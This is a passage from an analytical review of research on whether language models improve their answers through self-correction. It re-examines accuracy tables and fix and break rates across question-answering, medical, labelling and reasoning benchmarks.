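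Each review prompt repeated the question and told the model to review its previous responses and give a final answer. The prompts didn't hint at an error, and the experiment used no oracle labels. The researchers ran a plain version, a chain-of-thought version and a third version labelled SC. They use "SC" for both self-correction and self-consistency, and it is unclear how the third version differed from the second. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, and language models judged the free-text ones.

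The table gives accuracy on the first answer and after the fifth review, averaged over the three versions.

| Model | DisambiguationQA, multiple choice | DisambiguationQA, free text | TinyTruthfulQA, multiple choice | TinyTruthfulQA, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 25.8% → 22.5% | 5.6% → 5.8% | 15.1% → 17.5% | 53.3% → 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.6% → 28.1% | 19.2% → 20.3% | 57.2% → 64.6% | 80.7% → 73.0% |
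| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.4% → 37.2% | 15.6% → 16.9% | 57.2% → 63.9% | 64.9% → 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 30.0% → 30.8% | 16.7% → 17.5% | 53.3% → 58.2% | 77.5% → 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.1% → 50.3% | 36.4% → 37.2% | 75.8% → 77.2% | 81.4% → 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.6% → 47.5% | 35.8% → 37.5% | 83.5% → 84.9% | 83.2% → 85.3% |

All six models improved on multiple-choice TinyTruthfulQA, by 4.0 points on average. If reviews had no effect, the chance of all six improving would be 1 in 64 for independent results, but it is higher here because the models answered the same 95 questions. On the multiple-choice pronoun questions, three models improved and three got worse.

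Weak first answers don't explain the lack of progress on pronouns. Kazemi and colleagues measured 48.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 36.7% for Llama 3.1 8B with a single answer, close to the first-pass scores here. First answers were wrong so often that a fix rate only 0.6 times the break rate would have raised average accuracy, but the review didn't reach even that ratio. Random switching would also fall short, because with about five options only one in four switches from a wrong answer would reach the right one.

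Averaging the six models gives the following accuracies by round.

| Task and format | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisambiguationQA, multiple choice | 36.3% | 35.7% | 36.9% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 36.1% |
| DisambiguationQA, free text | 21.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 23.3% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| TinyTruthfulQA, multiple choice | 57.0% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 60.9% | 61.1% |
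| TinyTruthfulQA, free text | 73.5% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 70.8% | 71.3% | 71.7% |

Rahmani and colleagues say that free-text answers improve quickly in the first round or two and then level off or get worse, while multiple-choice answers improve slowly and steadily. But each pattern holds on only one of the two tests. Free-text accuracy on TinyTruthfulQA fell in the first round and never recovered, and multiple-choice accuracy on DisambiguationQA went up and down without a trend.

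### What cumulative accuracy counts

The discrepancy may come from the measure in their main graph, which they call cumulative accuracy and do not define. One of the researchers had defined it in an earlier paper, *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (Krishna, 2023), where a question counts towards cumulative accuracy if the model chose the correct option at least once up to that round. A model that starts with the right answer and then abandons it is therefore still counted as correct.

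By this definition, the score can never fall, and even random guessing raises it. One guess among five options is right 20% of the time, but six independent guesses include the right option 74% of the time. Krishna tested GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice TruthfulQA over seven rounds and found that cumulative accuracy rose while accuracy in each round fell sharply. At the higher of two temperatures, random guessing had a higher cumulative score than the model within five rounds.

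The 2025 paper may not use the same definition. Rahmani and colleagues describe declines when they discuss the graph, which would be impossible under that definition. The tables above avoid the problem because they use the accuracy of the answers given in each round.

### Logit inertia

A logit is the raw score that a model gives an option before it turns the scores into probabilities. With logits ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, the probability of option *i* is

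*p*ᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

If a wrong option's logit is 2 higher than the right one's, the wrong option is about seven times as likely. A review can change the model's preferred option only if its reasoning closes that gap. Rahmani and colleagues use the term "logit inertia" for cases where the model reconsiders but its first choice stays ahead.

Their evidence is the number of flips, as they do not report the logits. On both tests, few multiple-choice answers flipped. Right answers mostly stayed right, and wrong ones were seldom corrected. Free-text answers flipped more often, and a growing share of those flips were for the worse as the rounds went on. They attribute this to semantic drift, in which successive rewrites move away from the question.

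The paper plots the flips without giving counts, but a minimum can be worked out from the accuracy tables, and for some models it is not small. With chain of thought, Llama 3.1 8B went from 51 right answers to 64 on multiple-choice TinyTruthfulQA after one review, so it must have corrected at least 13 of its 44 errors, or 30%. Two rounds later it had fallen to 53. In the SC version of the pronoun test, Qwen2.5-3B went from 38 right answers to 30 and then to 39. The larger Qwen model fits the description better, with 70 or 71 right answers in every round of the SC version of TinyTruthfulQA.

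Some of the unchanged answers that were scored as wrong may be right. The paper prints Llama's replies to the question about the engineer and the client, for which the two formats have contradictory answer keys. In the free-text key, the policy is the client's and the client must pay, while in the multiple-choice key the policy is the engineer's and the engineer must pay. Llama switched to option D at the first review, with the explanation that the policy at issue was the client's and the client must pay, and kept D for the remaining rounds. The program counted D as wrong, although it matches the free-text key. The contradiction may be a printing error, but if the scoring used the printed multiple-choice key, some of the apparent inertia comes from mislabelled items.

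### Misconceptions and the wording of the review

Earlier experiments with GPT-3.5 show that multiple-choice answers are not generally stable. In Krishna's test, the prompt told the model to evaluate the facts behind its answer and keep the answer if there were no errors. Even so, about 45% of answers went from right to wrong at the first review, and only about 15% from wrong to right.

*Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested other wordings on all 817 questions over ten rounds. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy from about 70% to about 45% in one round. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.2% when the prompt only repeated the question, and from 68.7% to 73.7% when it also asked for relevant facts.

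Repeating the question produced a net gain of about 42 correct answers, which is statistically significant unless more than 459 answers switched between right and wrong. This is one of the larger gains from intrinsic self-correction on a fixed-answer test, and the prompt didn't ask the model to check its answer.

Krishna and colleagues attribute the losses to apologies. Every reply to "Are you sure?" began with an apology, and a model that has just apologised is likely to change its answer. Apologies fell to 44% of replies when the researchers repeated the question and to zero when they asked for facts. But results were slightly better when they repeated the question than when they asked for facts, so apologies can't be the whole explanation.

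They also report that repeating the question beat self-consistency, by about 73% to 66%. This comparison is hard to trust because self-consistency, a majority vote over samples from the same prompt, scored below the model's first answer. Such a vote normally does at least as well as a single sample.

In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, patterns in the answer options can give away the correct answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree can in theory use these patterns to score 79.6% without seeing the question. A second look at the options could therefore raise a model's score by making the patterns more noticeable, without correcting a misconception. The benchmark's creators have since made a new multiple-choice version.

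### Critiques of several answers at once

Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, also report a gain on TruthfulQA, but with free-text answers. Repeatedly asking a model to review its answer may imply that the last one was wrong. To avoid this, they had GPT-3.5 write four independent answers to each question and a critique of each. The model then received all four answers with their critiques and answered again.

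The ablation was the same procedure without the critiques. The second test was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages and have short free-form answers. People checked 1,000 of these answers. The TruthfulQA scores measure how much closer an answer is to true reference answers than to false ones, using word overlap (ROUGE-1) or a trained similarity measure (BLEURT).

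| Test and measure | Single answer | Four answers, no critiques | Four answers with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, ROUGE-1 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| TruthfulQA, BLEURT | 66.8 | 60.7 | 72.8 |
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 80.3% | 80.8% | 76.2% |

This comparison isolates the effect of the critiques better than most because both procedures start from four answers, though the critiques also take four extra calls. On HotpotQA, the procedure with critiques produced 46 fewer right answers out of 1,000, a drop too large to attribute to chance unless more than half of all answers switched between right and wrong. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern less strongly. Its ROUGE-1 score on TruthfulQA was 53.8 both with critiques and for a single answer, and its HotpotQA accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.5%.

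Li and colleagues then tried the ordinary method, in which the model sees each answer before it writes the next. They found no significant difference between this method and independent answers, but on HotpotQA the difference was large. Without critiques, the ordinary method was 69.7% accurate, compared with 80.8% for independent answers. Critiques raised its accuracy to 71.9%, still well below the 80.2% for a single answer. A study that compared only the ordinary method with and without critiques would have found a benefit from critiques.

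### First-pass reliability and difficulty

Li and colleagues sorted the HotpotQA questions by human-rated difficulty and by how many of the four answers were right, to explain the loss on that benchmark. On easy questions, critiques helped only when most but not all of the answers were wrong. On hard questions, critiques helped unless all four answers were right. Results for medium questions fell in between, with some irregularity.

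The model gave mostly wrong answers to only a few easy questions, so the researchers created more such cases. They changed facts in the source passages, such as a singer's nationality, and collected the model's answers to the altered passages. They then presented those answers as the model's answers to the original question. With ten answers per question, critiques stopped helping once about 20% of the answers were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones.

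Part of this pattern follows from the break-even rule. The effect of difficulty is more informative, because it appears among questions with the same share of right answers. Li and colleagues also found that the critiques made the model less likely to follow the majority of its earlier answers. They see this as more sophisticated decision-making, but it lowers accuracy whenever the majority is right.

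A user without an answer key can't tell how many of the first answers are right, and asking the model doesn't help. GPT-3.5 rated its understanding of 20 questions it always got right and 20 it always got wrong on a scale from −5 to 5, and typically gave itself 4 or 5 on both sets. Li and colleagues suggest using agreement among the answers instead, and reviewing only when the answers disagree. That rule would miss errors the model makes consistently.

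### Medical exams and research abstracts

*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tested self-correction on three sets of medical questions: MedQA, from US licensing exams; HeadQA, from Spanish specialist exams; and PubMedQA, which asks about the findings in abstracts of biomedical papers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini first answered with chain of thought. A second prompt then instructed the model to check its reasoning for factual errors or logical flaws, and either confirm its answer or write a new one. This was repeated until the model confirmed its answer, for up to ten rounds.

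| Test and model | Items | Chain of thought | After review | Approximate change in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, GPT-4o | 1,273 | 87.8% | 88.8% | +13 |
| MedQA, GPT-4o-mini | 1,273 | 74.8% | 76.0% | +15 |
| HeadQA, GPT-4o | 244 | 91.4% | 90.6% | −2 |
| HeadQA, GPT-4o-mini | 244 | 79.1% | 79.1% | 0 |
| PubMedQA, GPT-4o | 500 | 70.8% | 69.0% | −9 |
| PubMedQA, GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 71.6% | 69.6% | −10 |

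Zhan and colleagues do not report how many answers self-correction fixed and how many it broke, so it is uncertain whether these changes are statistically significant. GPT-4o's gain on MedQA would be significant only if no more than about 44 answers switched between right and wrong, and its loss on PubMedQA only if no more than about 21 did. The HeadQA results show no effect either way.

Further rounds of self-correction added little accuracy. Zhan and colleagues plot accuracy by round but don't list the values. The curves settle after a few rounds, with small fluctuations for GPT-4o and larger ones for GPT-4o-mini on MedQA. On PubMedQA, they are almost flat.

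The main reason is that the models usually approved their first answers. GPT-4o did so on more than 85% of the questions in each set. On PubMedQA, it therefore revised fewer than 75 of its 500 first answers, although 146 of them were wrong. At least 71 errors passed the first check, and further rounds could not correct them because the review ended once an answer was approved.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that self-correction helps on MedQA because reviewing the several steps of a diagnosis can expose an inconsistency, whereas a model that has misread the evidence on PubMedQA is likely to misread it again. This explanation is plausible but untested. Even the gain on MedQA is in doubt, because Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini did best on US medical licensing questions when it did not review its answers.

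### Which fixed-answer tasks gained

The best evidence that self-correction improves accuracy comes from multiple-choice TruthfulQA, but only with a neutral prompt. Accuracy rose for all six models in one study and by five points for GPT-3.5 in another, while asking "Are you sure?" lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 25 points on the same questions. Accuracy may have risen by about a point on MedQA. It did not rise on DisambiguationQA or HeadQA, and it probably fell slightly on PubMedQA.

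These results conflict with Li and colleagues' rule that review helps most when questions are hard and first answers are unreliable. Under that rule, accuracy should have risen more on DisambiguationQA than on TruthfulQA, and more on PubMedQA than on MedQA. But GPT-4o's accuracy rose on MedQA, where it started at 87.8%, and fell on PubMedQA, where it started at 70.8%. Li and colleagues found their pattern within a single test with free-form answers, and it may not hold between tests. A model with a low score has more errors to correct, but it must also be able to detect them.

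TruthfulQA may be well suited to self-correction. Its questions elicit common misconceptions that a model may know enough to reject, and a second attempt can use that knowledge. The pronoun questions depend on reading a difficult text, and the review adds no information to that text. The gain on WSC with metacognitive prompting doesn't contradict this, because that prompt also changed how the model read the text before its first judgement.

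The studies also disagree about whether models tend to keep their multiple-choice answers after review, but they used different models and review prompts. Rahmani and colleagues used a mild instruction to review earlier responses, Krishna's prompts often led GPT-3.5 to apologise, and Zhan and colleagues let the model stop as soon as it accepted its answer. Running all three prompts on the same saved first answers would show how much of this tendency comes from the multiple-choice format and how much from the prompt wording.

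## Labelling text: topics, ratings and research codes

People often use language models to sort large collections of text, such as reviews by rating, news by topic or emails by theme. This differs from an exam-style benchmark in two ways. The user normally has some texts that people have already labelled, so a prompt can show the model its past mistakes. Most texts in a collection also don't belong to any given category, so one label may be much less reliable than another, and it can help to review only the less reliable one.

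### Showing a model its earlier mistakes

Few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, puts several labelled texts in the prompt before the one the model must label. *Corrective In-Context Learning* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) added the model's own earlier labels to such a prompt. The model first labels the new text after seeing eight labelled examples, then labels each of the eight using the other seven as examples. The final prompt gives every example with a "Predicted label" and a "Correct label", followed by the new text with its predicted label and a blank for the correct one.

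In one of Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's prompts, the model sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. The example "What does Ms., Miss, and Mrs. stand for?" has the predicted label "description" and the correct label "abbreviation". The new question is "What are the stars made of?", which the model has labelled "description" instead of "entity". The researchers expected the model to learn from the corrected examples and fix similar mistakes in new texts.

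The true labels in the examples come from people, so this is not purely intrinsic self-correction. But the ordinary few-shot prompt contains the same labels, so the comparison still tests what the model gains from seeing its earlier answers.

They tested four open models with six to eight billion parameters on 17 datasets, covering sentiment, topics, hate speech, irony and other categories. They also varied how many of the eight examples the model had originally got wrong. The scores are macro-F1, the average of each label's F1 score, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's scores with the ordinary prompt and then the corrective one, averaged over five selections of examples.

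| Dataset | Labels | 25% of examples corrected | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 91.2 → 90.7 | 90.2 → 86.3 | 85.2 → 40.5 | 86.0 → 12.9 |
| AG News (topics) | 4 | 83.7 → 84.0 | 84.1 → 83.0 | 68.7 → 56.0 | 83.6 → 13.5 |
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 74.6 → 74.5 | 75.8 → 75.6 | 77.7 → 69.6 | 66.8 → 13.4 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 84.0 → 84.2 | 80.5 → 84.6 | 81.6 → 86.6 | 78.8 → 12.8 |

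Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that corrective prompts consistently do worse, and that swapping labels in the examples confuses the model about the task. The scores at 100% suggest a simpler explanation. In those prompts, the correct label differs from the predicted one in all eight examples, so a model that follows the pattern will change every label it is given. On a second set of film reviews with two labels, Qwen2.5 scored 90.2 with the ordinary prompt and 9.8 with the corrective one. Reversing every answer would produce a score of 9.8, whereas a confused model would have scored about 50.

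The share of corrected examples therefore seems to work as a hint about how often the first label is wrong. A prompt in which six of eight labels need changing badly misleads a model that is right 85% of the time. When two of eight labels needed changing, closer to these models' real error rates on many of the tasks, Llama's average over all 17 datasets fell by less than 0.1 points. When four of eight did, the average loss was 3.2 points for Llama, 2.9 for Mistral, 1.5 for GPT-J and only 0.1 for Qwen, which gained on 11 of the 17 datasets. The corrective prompt had no clear benefit at any setting, and it requires extra model calls.

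Models may learn more from a wrong solution that includes its working than from a wrong label, because the working can show where the reasoning failed. In mathematics, *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (2025) reports better results from showing models wrong answers beside right ones than from adding explanations of the errors.

A similar prompt worked well when the predicted labels came from a different model. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 the predicted labels and confidence of RoBERTa-Large, a small model that they had fine-tuned on each task's full training set. GPT-3.5 averaged 81.3 on GLUE tasks with ordinary few-shot prompting, the small model averaged 88.7, and the two together averaged 89.9. On two of the three tasks analysed in detail, GPT-3.5 overrode the small model on only about 0.2%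 of items, so most of the improvement over few-shot prompting came from knowledge that GPT-3.5 did not have.

Examples of corrections have also helped a model review its own work in named-entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and other things in a sentence. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave the model 100 labelled sentences from each of five subject areas. A single review, with examples of errors and their corrections, raised average F1 from 79.4 to 80.5. Three separate reviews, for words wrongly marked as names, missed names and names in the wrong category, raised it to 81.9. As in semantic role labelling, the answer has many parts that the model can correct during a review.

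The same study compares self-correction with self-consistency, which here means a majority vote over three answers. DeepSeek-V3 labelled sentences to train a small model, and the researchers refined only the least confident half of the labels. The small model scored 83.0 without refinement, 83.8 with self-correction and 83.7 with self-consistency. Self-correction needed one extra call per refined sentence, and self-consistency needed two.

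### The same second pass for people and models

A review might fail because the task leaves nothing to reconsider. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tests this by giving the same two passes to five models and to crowdworkers, with about five workers per item.

The first task was to rate the sentiment of 908 IMDb film reviews from 1 to 10. The score is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and true ratings, so lower is better. MalAlgoQA has 709 multiple-choice items, where the task is to pick the rationale that best explains a given answer to a mathematics question. TISER has 250 questions about the order of events, with free-form answers that a language model graded.

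| Reviser | IMDb error | Relative improvement on IMDb | MalAlgoQA accuracy | TISER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | −5.1% | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | −11.5% | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | −29.2% | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | −14.8% | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
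| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | −8.4% | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| People, average | 2.43 → 2.00 | +17.8% | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

After self-correction, people improved on all three tasks, but every model got worse at rating films. The models' decline looks larger than it is because the errors are squared. Taking the square root gives Claude's typical error, which rose from 1.26 to 1.43 points on the ten-point scale.

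People also had more to correct on IMDb, where their average error even after revision was larger than the first-pass error of four of the five models. Selecting the three best annotators favours people somewhat, but it gives a better comparison because they had little more room for improvement than Claude. Their error started at 1.60, level with Claude's, and fell to 1.21 after revision.

A more serious reason for doubt is that people revised one another's answers as well as their own, and the study's agreement figures for the second pass combine both kinds of revision. If the accuracy figures do too, some of the human gain comes from seeing a second opinion, which is external feedback.

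The wording of the second prompt probably hurt the models' accuracy. It presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, told the model to agree or disagree, and added that agreement was not required. When the researchers instead told models to revise an IMDb rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes, and their accuracy still fell, but by less.

### A check or a fresh attempt

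The study's main claim is that a model's revision is a fresh attempt at the question rather than a check of the first answer. To test this, the researchers had each model answer every question ten more times without its first answer in the prompt, and ten more times with the first answer and the review prompt. If the review works as a check, answers in the second condition should be more accurate.

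On MalAlgoQA, the two conditions differed by no more than half a percentage point for four of the five models. Claude did worse with the review, at 80.9% against 82.9%. On TISER, four models showed no significant difference, but Claude did better with the review, at 54.8% against 53.0% (p = 0.002). The paper states that no model gained significantly, which its table contradicts. The gain is only four or five questions, and repeating the same 250 questions can't show whether it would hold on other questions.

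On MalAlgoQA, models changed their wrong answers at a higher rate than their right ones, which the researchers take as a sign that models can detect their errors. Answering again from scratch would produce the same pattern. If a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time makes a fresh attempt, it will change 5% of its right answers and at least 95% of its wrong ones without having checked any of them. Its average accuracy will stay at 95%, because as many wrong answers become right as right answers become wrong. This is close to what happened on MalAlgoQA.

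The film ratings fit this account less well. All five models were significantly less accurate when they revised a rating than when they rated the film again from scratch. Claude's error was 2.05 after a review and 1.59 after a fresh attempt. The researchers suggest that reviewing pulls a model's ratings towards its usual default. The instruction to agree or disagree could also explain the drop in accuracy. Most first ratings were already close to the true one, so if the instruction pushed a model to disagree, its revised rating would often be further away.

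They also offer the general explanation that, without external information, a model's revision cannot reduce its uncertainty about the answer. This is too strong, because a question can contain enough information to settle the answer even if the first attempt failed to use it. That is why chain of thought can raise accuracy without adding any facts. If people revised without outside help, as the study describes, their gains also count against the explanation. The results support the narrower conclusion that these models rarely made good use of a second look.

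Self-correction didn't help the newer models on MalAlgoQA, the only task they were tested on. Over five runs, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. Neither model was tested on the film ratings, where the older models lost the most accuracy.

### Reviewing only the positive labels

When a model decides whether a text belongs to a category, it often makes one kind of error more than the other. In *Automate Knowledge Concept Tagging on Math Questions with LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) had models decide whether school mathematics questions matched concepts such as "adding and subtracting whole tens". Only 186 of the 1,359 question-concept pairs in their dataset were true matches. With detailed definitions of the concepts, GPT-4 found 88% of the true matches (its recall), but only 48% of the pairs it labelled as matches were correct (its precision).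 Llama 2 70B had a recall of 95% and a precision of 17%.

They therefore had each model review only its positive labels, with a neutral request to say whether the earlier answer was correct or wrong. They avoided "are you sure" because it led models to reverse their answers every time. In one successful case, GPT-4 had matched "58 − 20" with the concept about whole tens, then withdrew the label on review because 58 is not a multiple of ten.

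Li and colleagues show the effect only in a chart and give no exact figures for precision and recall after the review. Precision and F1 rose for every model, with larger gains for GPT-4 and almost none for Llama 2. Recall could not rise, because this kind of review removes positive labels and never adds any.

An example shows why it can still be worthwhile. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 emails belong to a category. The model labels 100 emails positive, 45 correctly and 55 wrongly, and misses the other five that belong to the category. A review then changes 60% of the wrong labels it covers and 20% of the right ones.

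| Procedure | Right positives | Wrong positives | Missed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 45 | 55 | 5 | 45% | 90% | 94.0% |
| Review positive labels only | 36 | 22 | 14 | 62% | 72% | 96.4% |
| Review all labels | 39 | 201 | 11 | 16% | 78% | 78.8% |

The same reviewer helps in one case and does great damage in the other, as the break-even rule predicts. Only 45% of the positive labels are right at first, so reviewing them helps if the fix rate is more than 0.8 times the break rate. Of the 900 negative labels, 895 are right, so reviewing them helps only if the fix rate is more than 179 times the break rate.

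Unlike a review guided by oracle labels, this one needs no answer key while it runs, because the system has access to the label it gave. Someone must still check a sample first to find out which label is unreliable. Accuracy is also a poor measure of success here. Rejecting all 100 positive labels would raise accuracy from its first-pass level to 95%, but the user would get no emails.

A better first pass can also prevent many of the errors. On a larger set of questions, *Knowledge Tagging System on Math Questions via LLMs with Flexible Demonstration Retriever* (2024) reports 78% precision and 95% recall for GPT-4 Turbo without worked examples or a review step. The questions differ, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

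### A second call for research codes

Social scientists label passages with research codes, which are themes they define in a codebook. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to apply six codes to about 3,000 emails in which Apache Software Foundation members discussed whether new software projects had succeeded. One code covers how well mentors had supported a project.

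The model gave a reason for each label. One author then checked 60 positive labels per code and found that 8% to 53% were wrong, depending on the code. Some didn't fit the code's definition, for instance because the model counted any mention of a mentor. Others came from emails in which people debated whether a criterion should matter instead of using it to judge the project.

For the four codes with the most errors, a second GPT-4o call received the email, the definition, the first call's reason and a description of these two kinds of error. It was told to reject a label only if none of the reasons for it were valid. The precision figures below are calculated from the published rates for the 60 checked labels.

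| Code | Precision before | Precision after | Share of right labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural alignment | 73% | 91% | 93% |
| Mentor engagement | 47% | 81% | 75% |
| Policy compliance | 80% | 91% | 100% |
| Technical and market value | 53% | 81% | 94% |

These gains are large, and three of the codes lost few correct labels. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because Dunivin and colleagues tested the second call on the same labels they had used to work out what it should look for.

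They also estimated F1 for the whole collection by adding a random sample of 150 emails. F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.88 for cultural alignment and from 0.83 to 0.87 for policy compliance. Judging from these scores and the published rates of positive labels, recall seems to have fallen from nearly 100% to a little under 90% for cultural alignment and stayed just under 90% for policy compliance.

The larger gains reported for the other two codes can't be right. Reported F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentor engagement and from 0.52 to 0.69 for technical and market value. Those figures imply that recall rose from about 60% to 72% and from about 48% to 59%, but a review that only removes labels can't raise recall. The likely cause is that the random sample was too small. It contained seven positive labels for mentor engagement before the review and five after it, although the second call had rejected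 34 of the 60 checked labels. If recall instead fell by as much as the checked labels suggest, F1 after the review would be about 0.58 for both codes, a small improvement.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit required a second call. Dunivin and colleagues decided only after the first pass that debates about a criterion should not count. The second prompt included this rule and the first did not, so the comparison has the weak first prompt that Huang and colleagues warned about. Rerunning the first pass with the rule in its prompt would show how much the review itself contributes. The review does have the advantage of adding few calls, since only the 15% of first-pass labels that were positive needed one.

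A model can also err mostly by being too strict. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini judge whether individual steps in mathematical solutions were sound. They compared its judgements with experts', then told the model which kinds of step it had judged too harshly and that it had accepted 83.1% of steps when the true figure was 91.3%. On 1,000 new steps, this feedback raised accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7% and halved the number of sound steps that the model rejected.

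The overall figure alone worked as well as the detailed feedback. This fits the results from the corrective prompts, where the share of corrected examples seemed to determine how often a model changed its labels. Murugaboopathy and colleagues found that the feedback made the model more lenient but no better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. Calling every step sound would have scored 91.6% without catching any errors. The same feedback can overcorrect a model that is already well calibrated, so their procedure tests each correction on a fresh set of expert labels and discards it if the model's acceptance rate has not moved closer to the experts'.

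## Whether a review step still helps models trained to reason

Developers use reinforcement learning to train many current models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. This chain of thought often contains a tentative answer, a check and sometimes a revision, so the model may have already reviewed its answer several times before giving it. A separate self-correction step can help only by finding errors that the model missed in those reviews.

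*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones across seven model families and six benchmarks. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' replies and in 3% to 15% of the ordinary models' replies.

### How often checks inside a reasoning trace correct anything

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in traces that four open reasoning models wrote on competition mathematics. Reflection steps, in which a model commented on or checked its own reasoning, often made up a third or more of the trace. In some of these steps the model changed its approach, and in others it rechecked an earlier result. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the result. A human annotator labelled 1,000 reflection steps and found 54 rechecks that corrected an error and 428 that confirmed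 the earlier result. GPT-5 found 48 corrective rechecks in the same sample.

The share of rechecks that correct something may vary with the problems. Long and colleagues also collected 10,000 labelled rechecks from older competition problems, and about 30% of those did. They don't explain the difference.

Rare corrections can still affect accuracy, because one trace may contain many rechecks. When the researchers interrupted every recheck they detected with an instruction to move on, average accuracy fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The traces became 11% to 13% shorter. Interrupting only the rechecks that resembled past unnecessary ones shortened the traces by 8% to 9% and changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction.

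In models trained to reason, the closest equivalent of a self-correction step is the part of the reasoning trace after the first candidate answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) measured this part in eight models. It made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the dataset, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Both studies used mathematics, where a model has many intermediate results to check, so the figures may not apply to tasks that ask for a yes/no answer or a label.

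### Adding a review on fixed-answer questions

Stav and colleagues ran the fullest recent test of an added review step, using five models on logic problems, reasoning questions and word games. Two of their benchmarks have fixed answers: 400 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) and 200 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). For these two, they used the three-step version, which includes a written critique. The numbers of fixed and broken answers below are calculated from their percentages.

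| Test and model | First answer | After review | Fixed | Broken | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH, Mistral Large | 27.8% | 26.5% | 34 | 39 | 12% | 35% |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 51 | 53 | 20% | 38% |
| BBEH, DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 42.8% | 28 | 13 | 11% | 8% |
| BBEH, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0% | 47.8% | 62 | 39 | 27% | 23% |
| BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 15 | 11 | 25% | 3% |
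| HLE, Mistral Large | 9.5% | 12.5% | 18 | 12 | 10% | 63% |
| HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 22 | 17 | 12% | 77% |
| HLE, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 30 | 17 | 17% | 63% |
| HLE, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 23.5% | 31 | 17 | 19% | 52% |
| HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 17 | 15 | 16% | 27% |

Stav and colleagues report a significant gain on every benchmark when they pool the models. On the BBEH questions, the review step corrected 190 wrong answers across the models and made 155 right answers wrong, a gain of 1.8 points with a p-value of 0.06. That gain would pass the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test, which tests for improvement but not for harm. The same is true of DeepSeek's gain on HLE, which they also mark as significant.

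The pooled gain on HLE is clearer, with 118 wrong answers corrected and 78 right answers made wrong. But all five models lost a larger share of their right answers than they corrected of their wrong ones. Accuracy rose because so many first answers were wrong. Four of the models started below 17%, no better than guessing among six options. At that level, even switching answers at random can raise a score, which may have happened with GPT-4.1-nano on the same exam.

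The two Gemini Pro models were the strongest and gained only four questions on BBEH and two on HLE. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models have less room to improve or already correct themselves while they reason. On BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro fixed 25% of its errors, more than the 18% or so it needed to break even given its 84% accuracy and its break rate. But this result rests on 26 changed outcomes, too few to distinguish it from chance.

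### Where the larger gains came from

The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, which are not fixed-answer questions. The model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of this may be due to better instructions, because only the review prompt included an instruction to check the clauses one by one.

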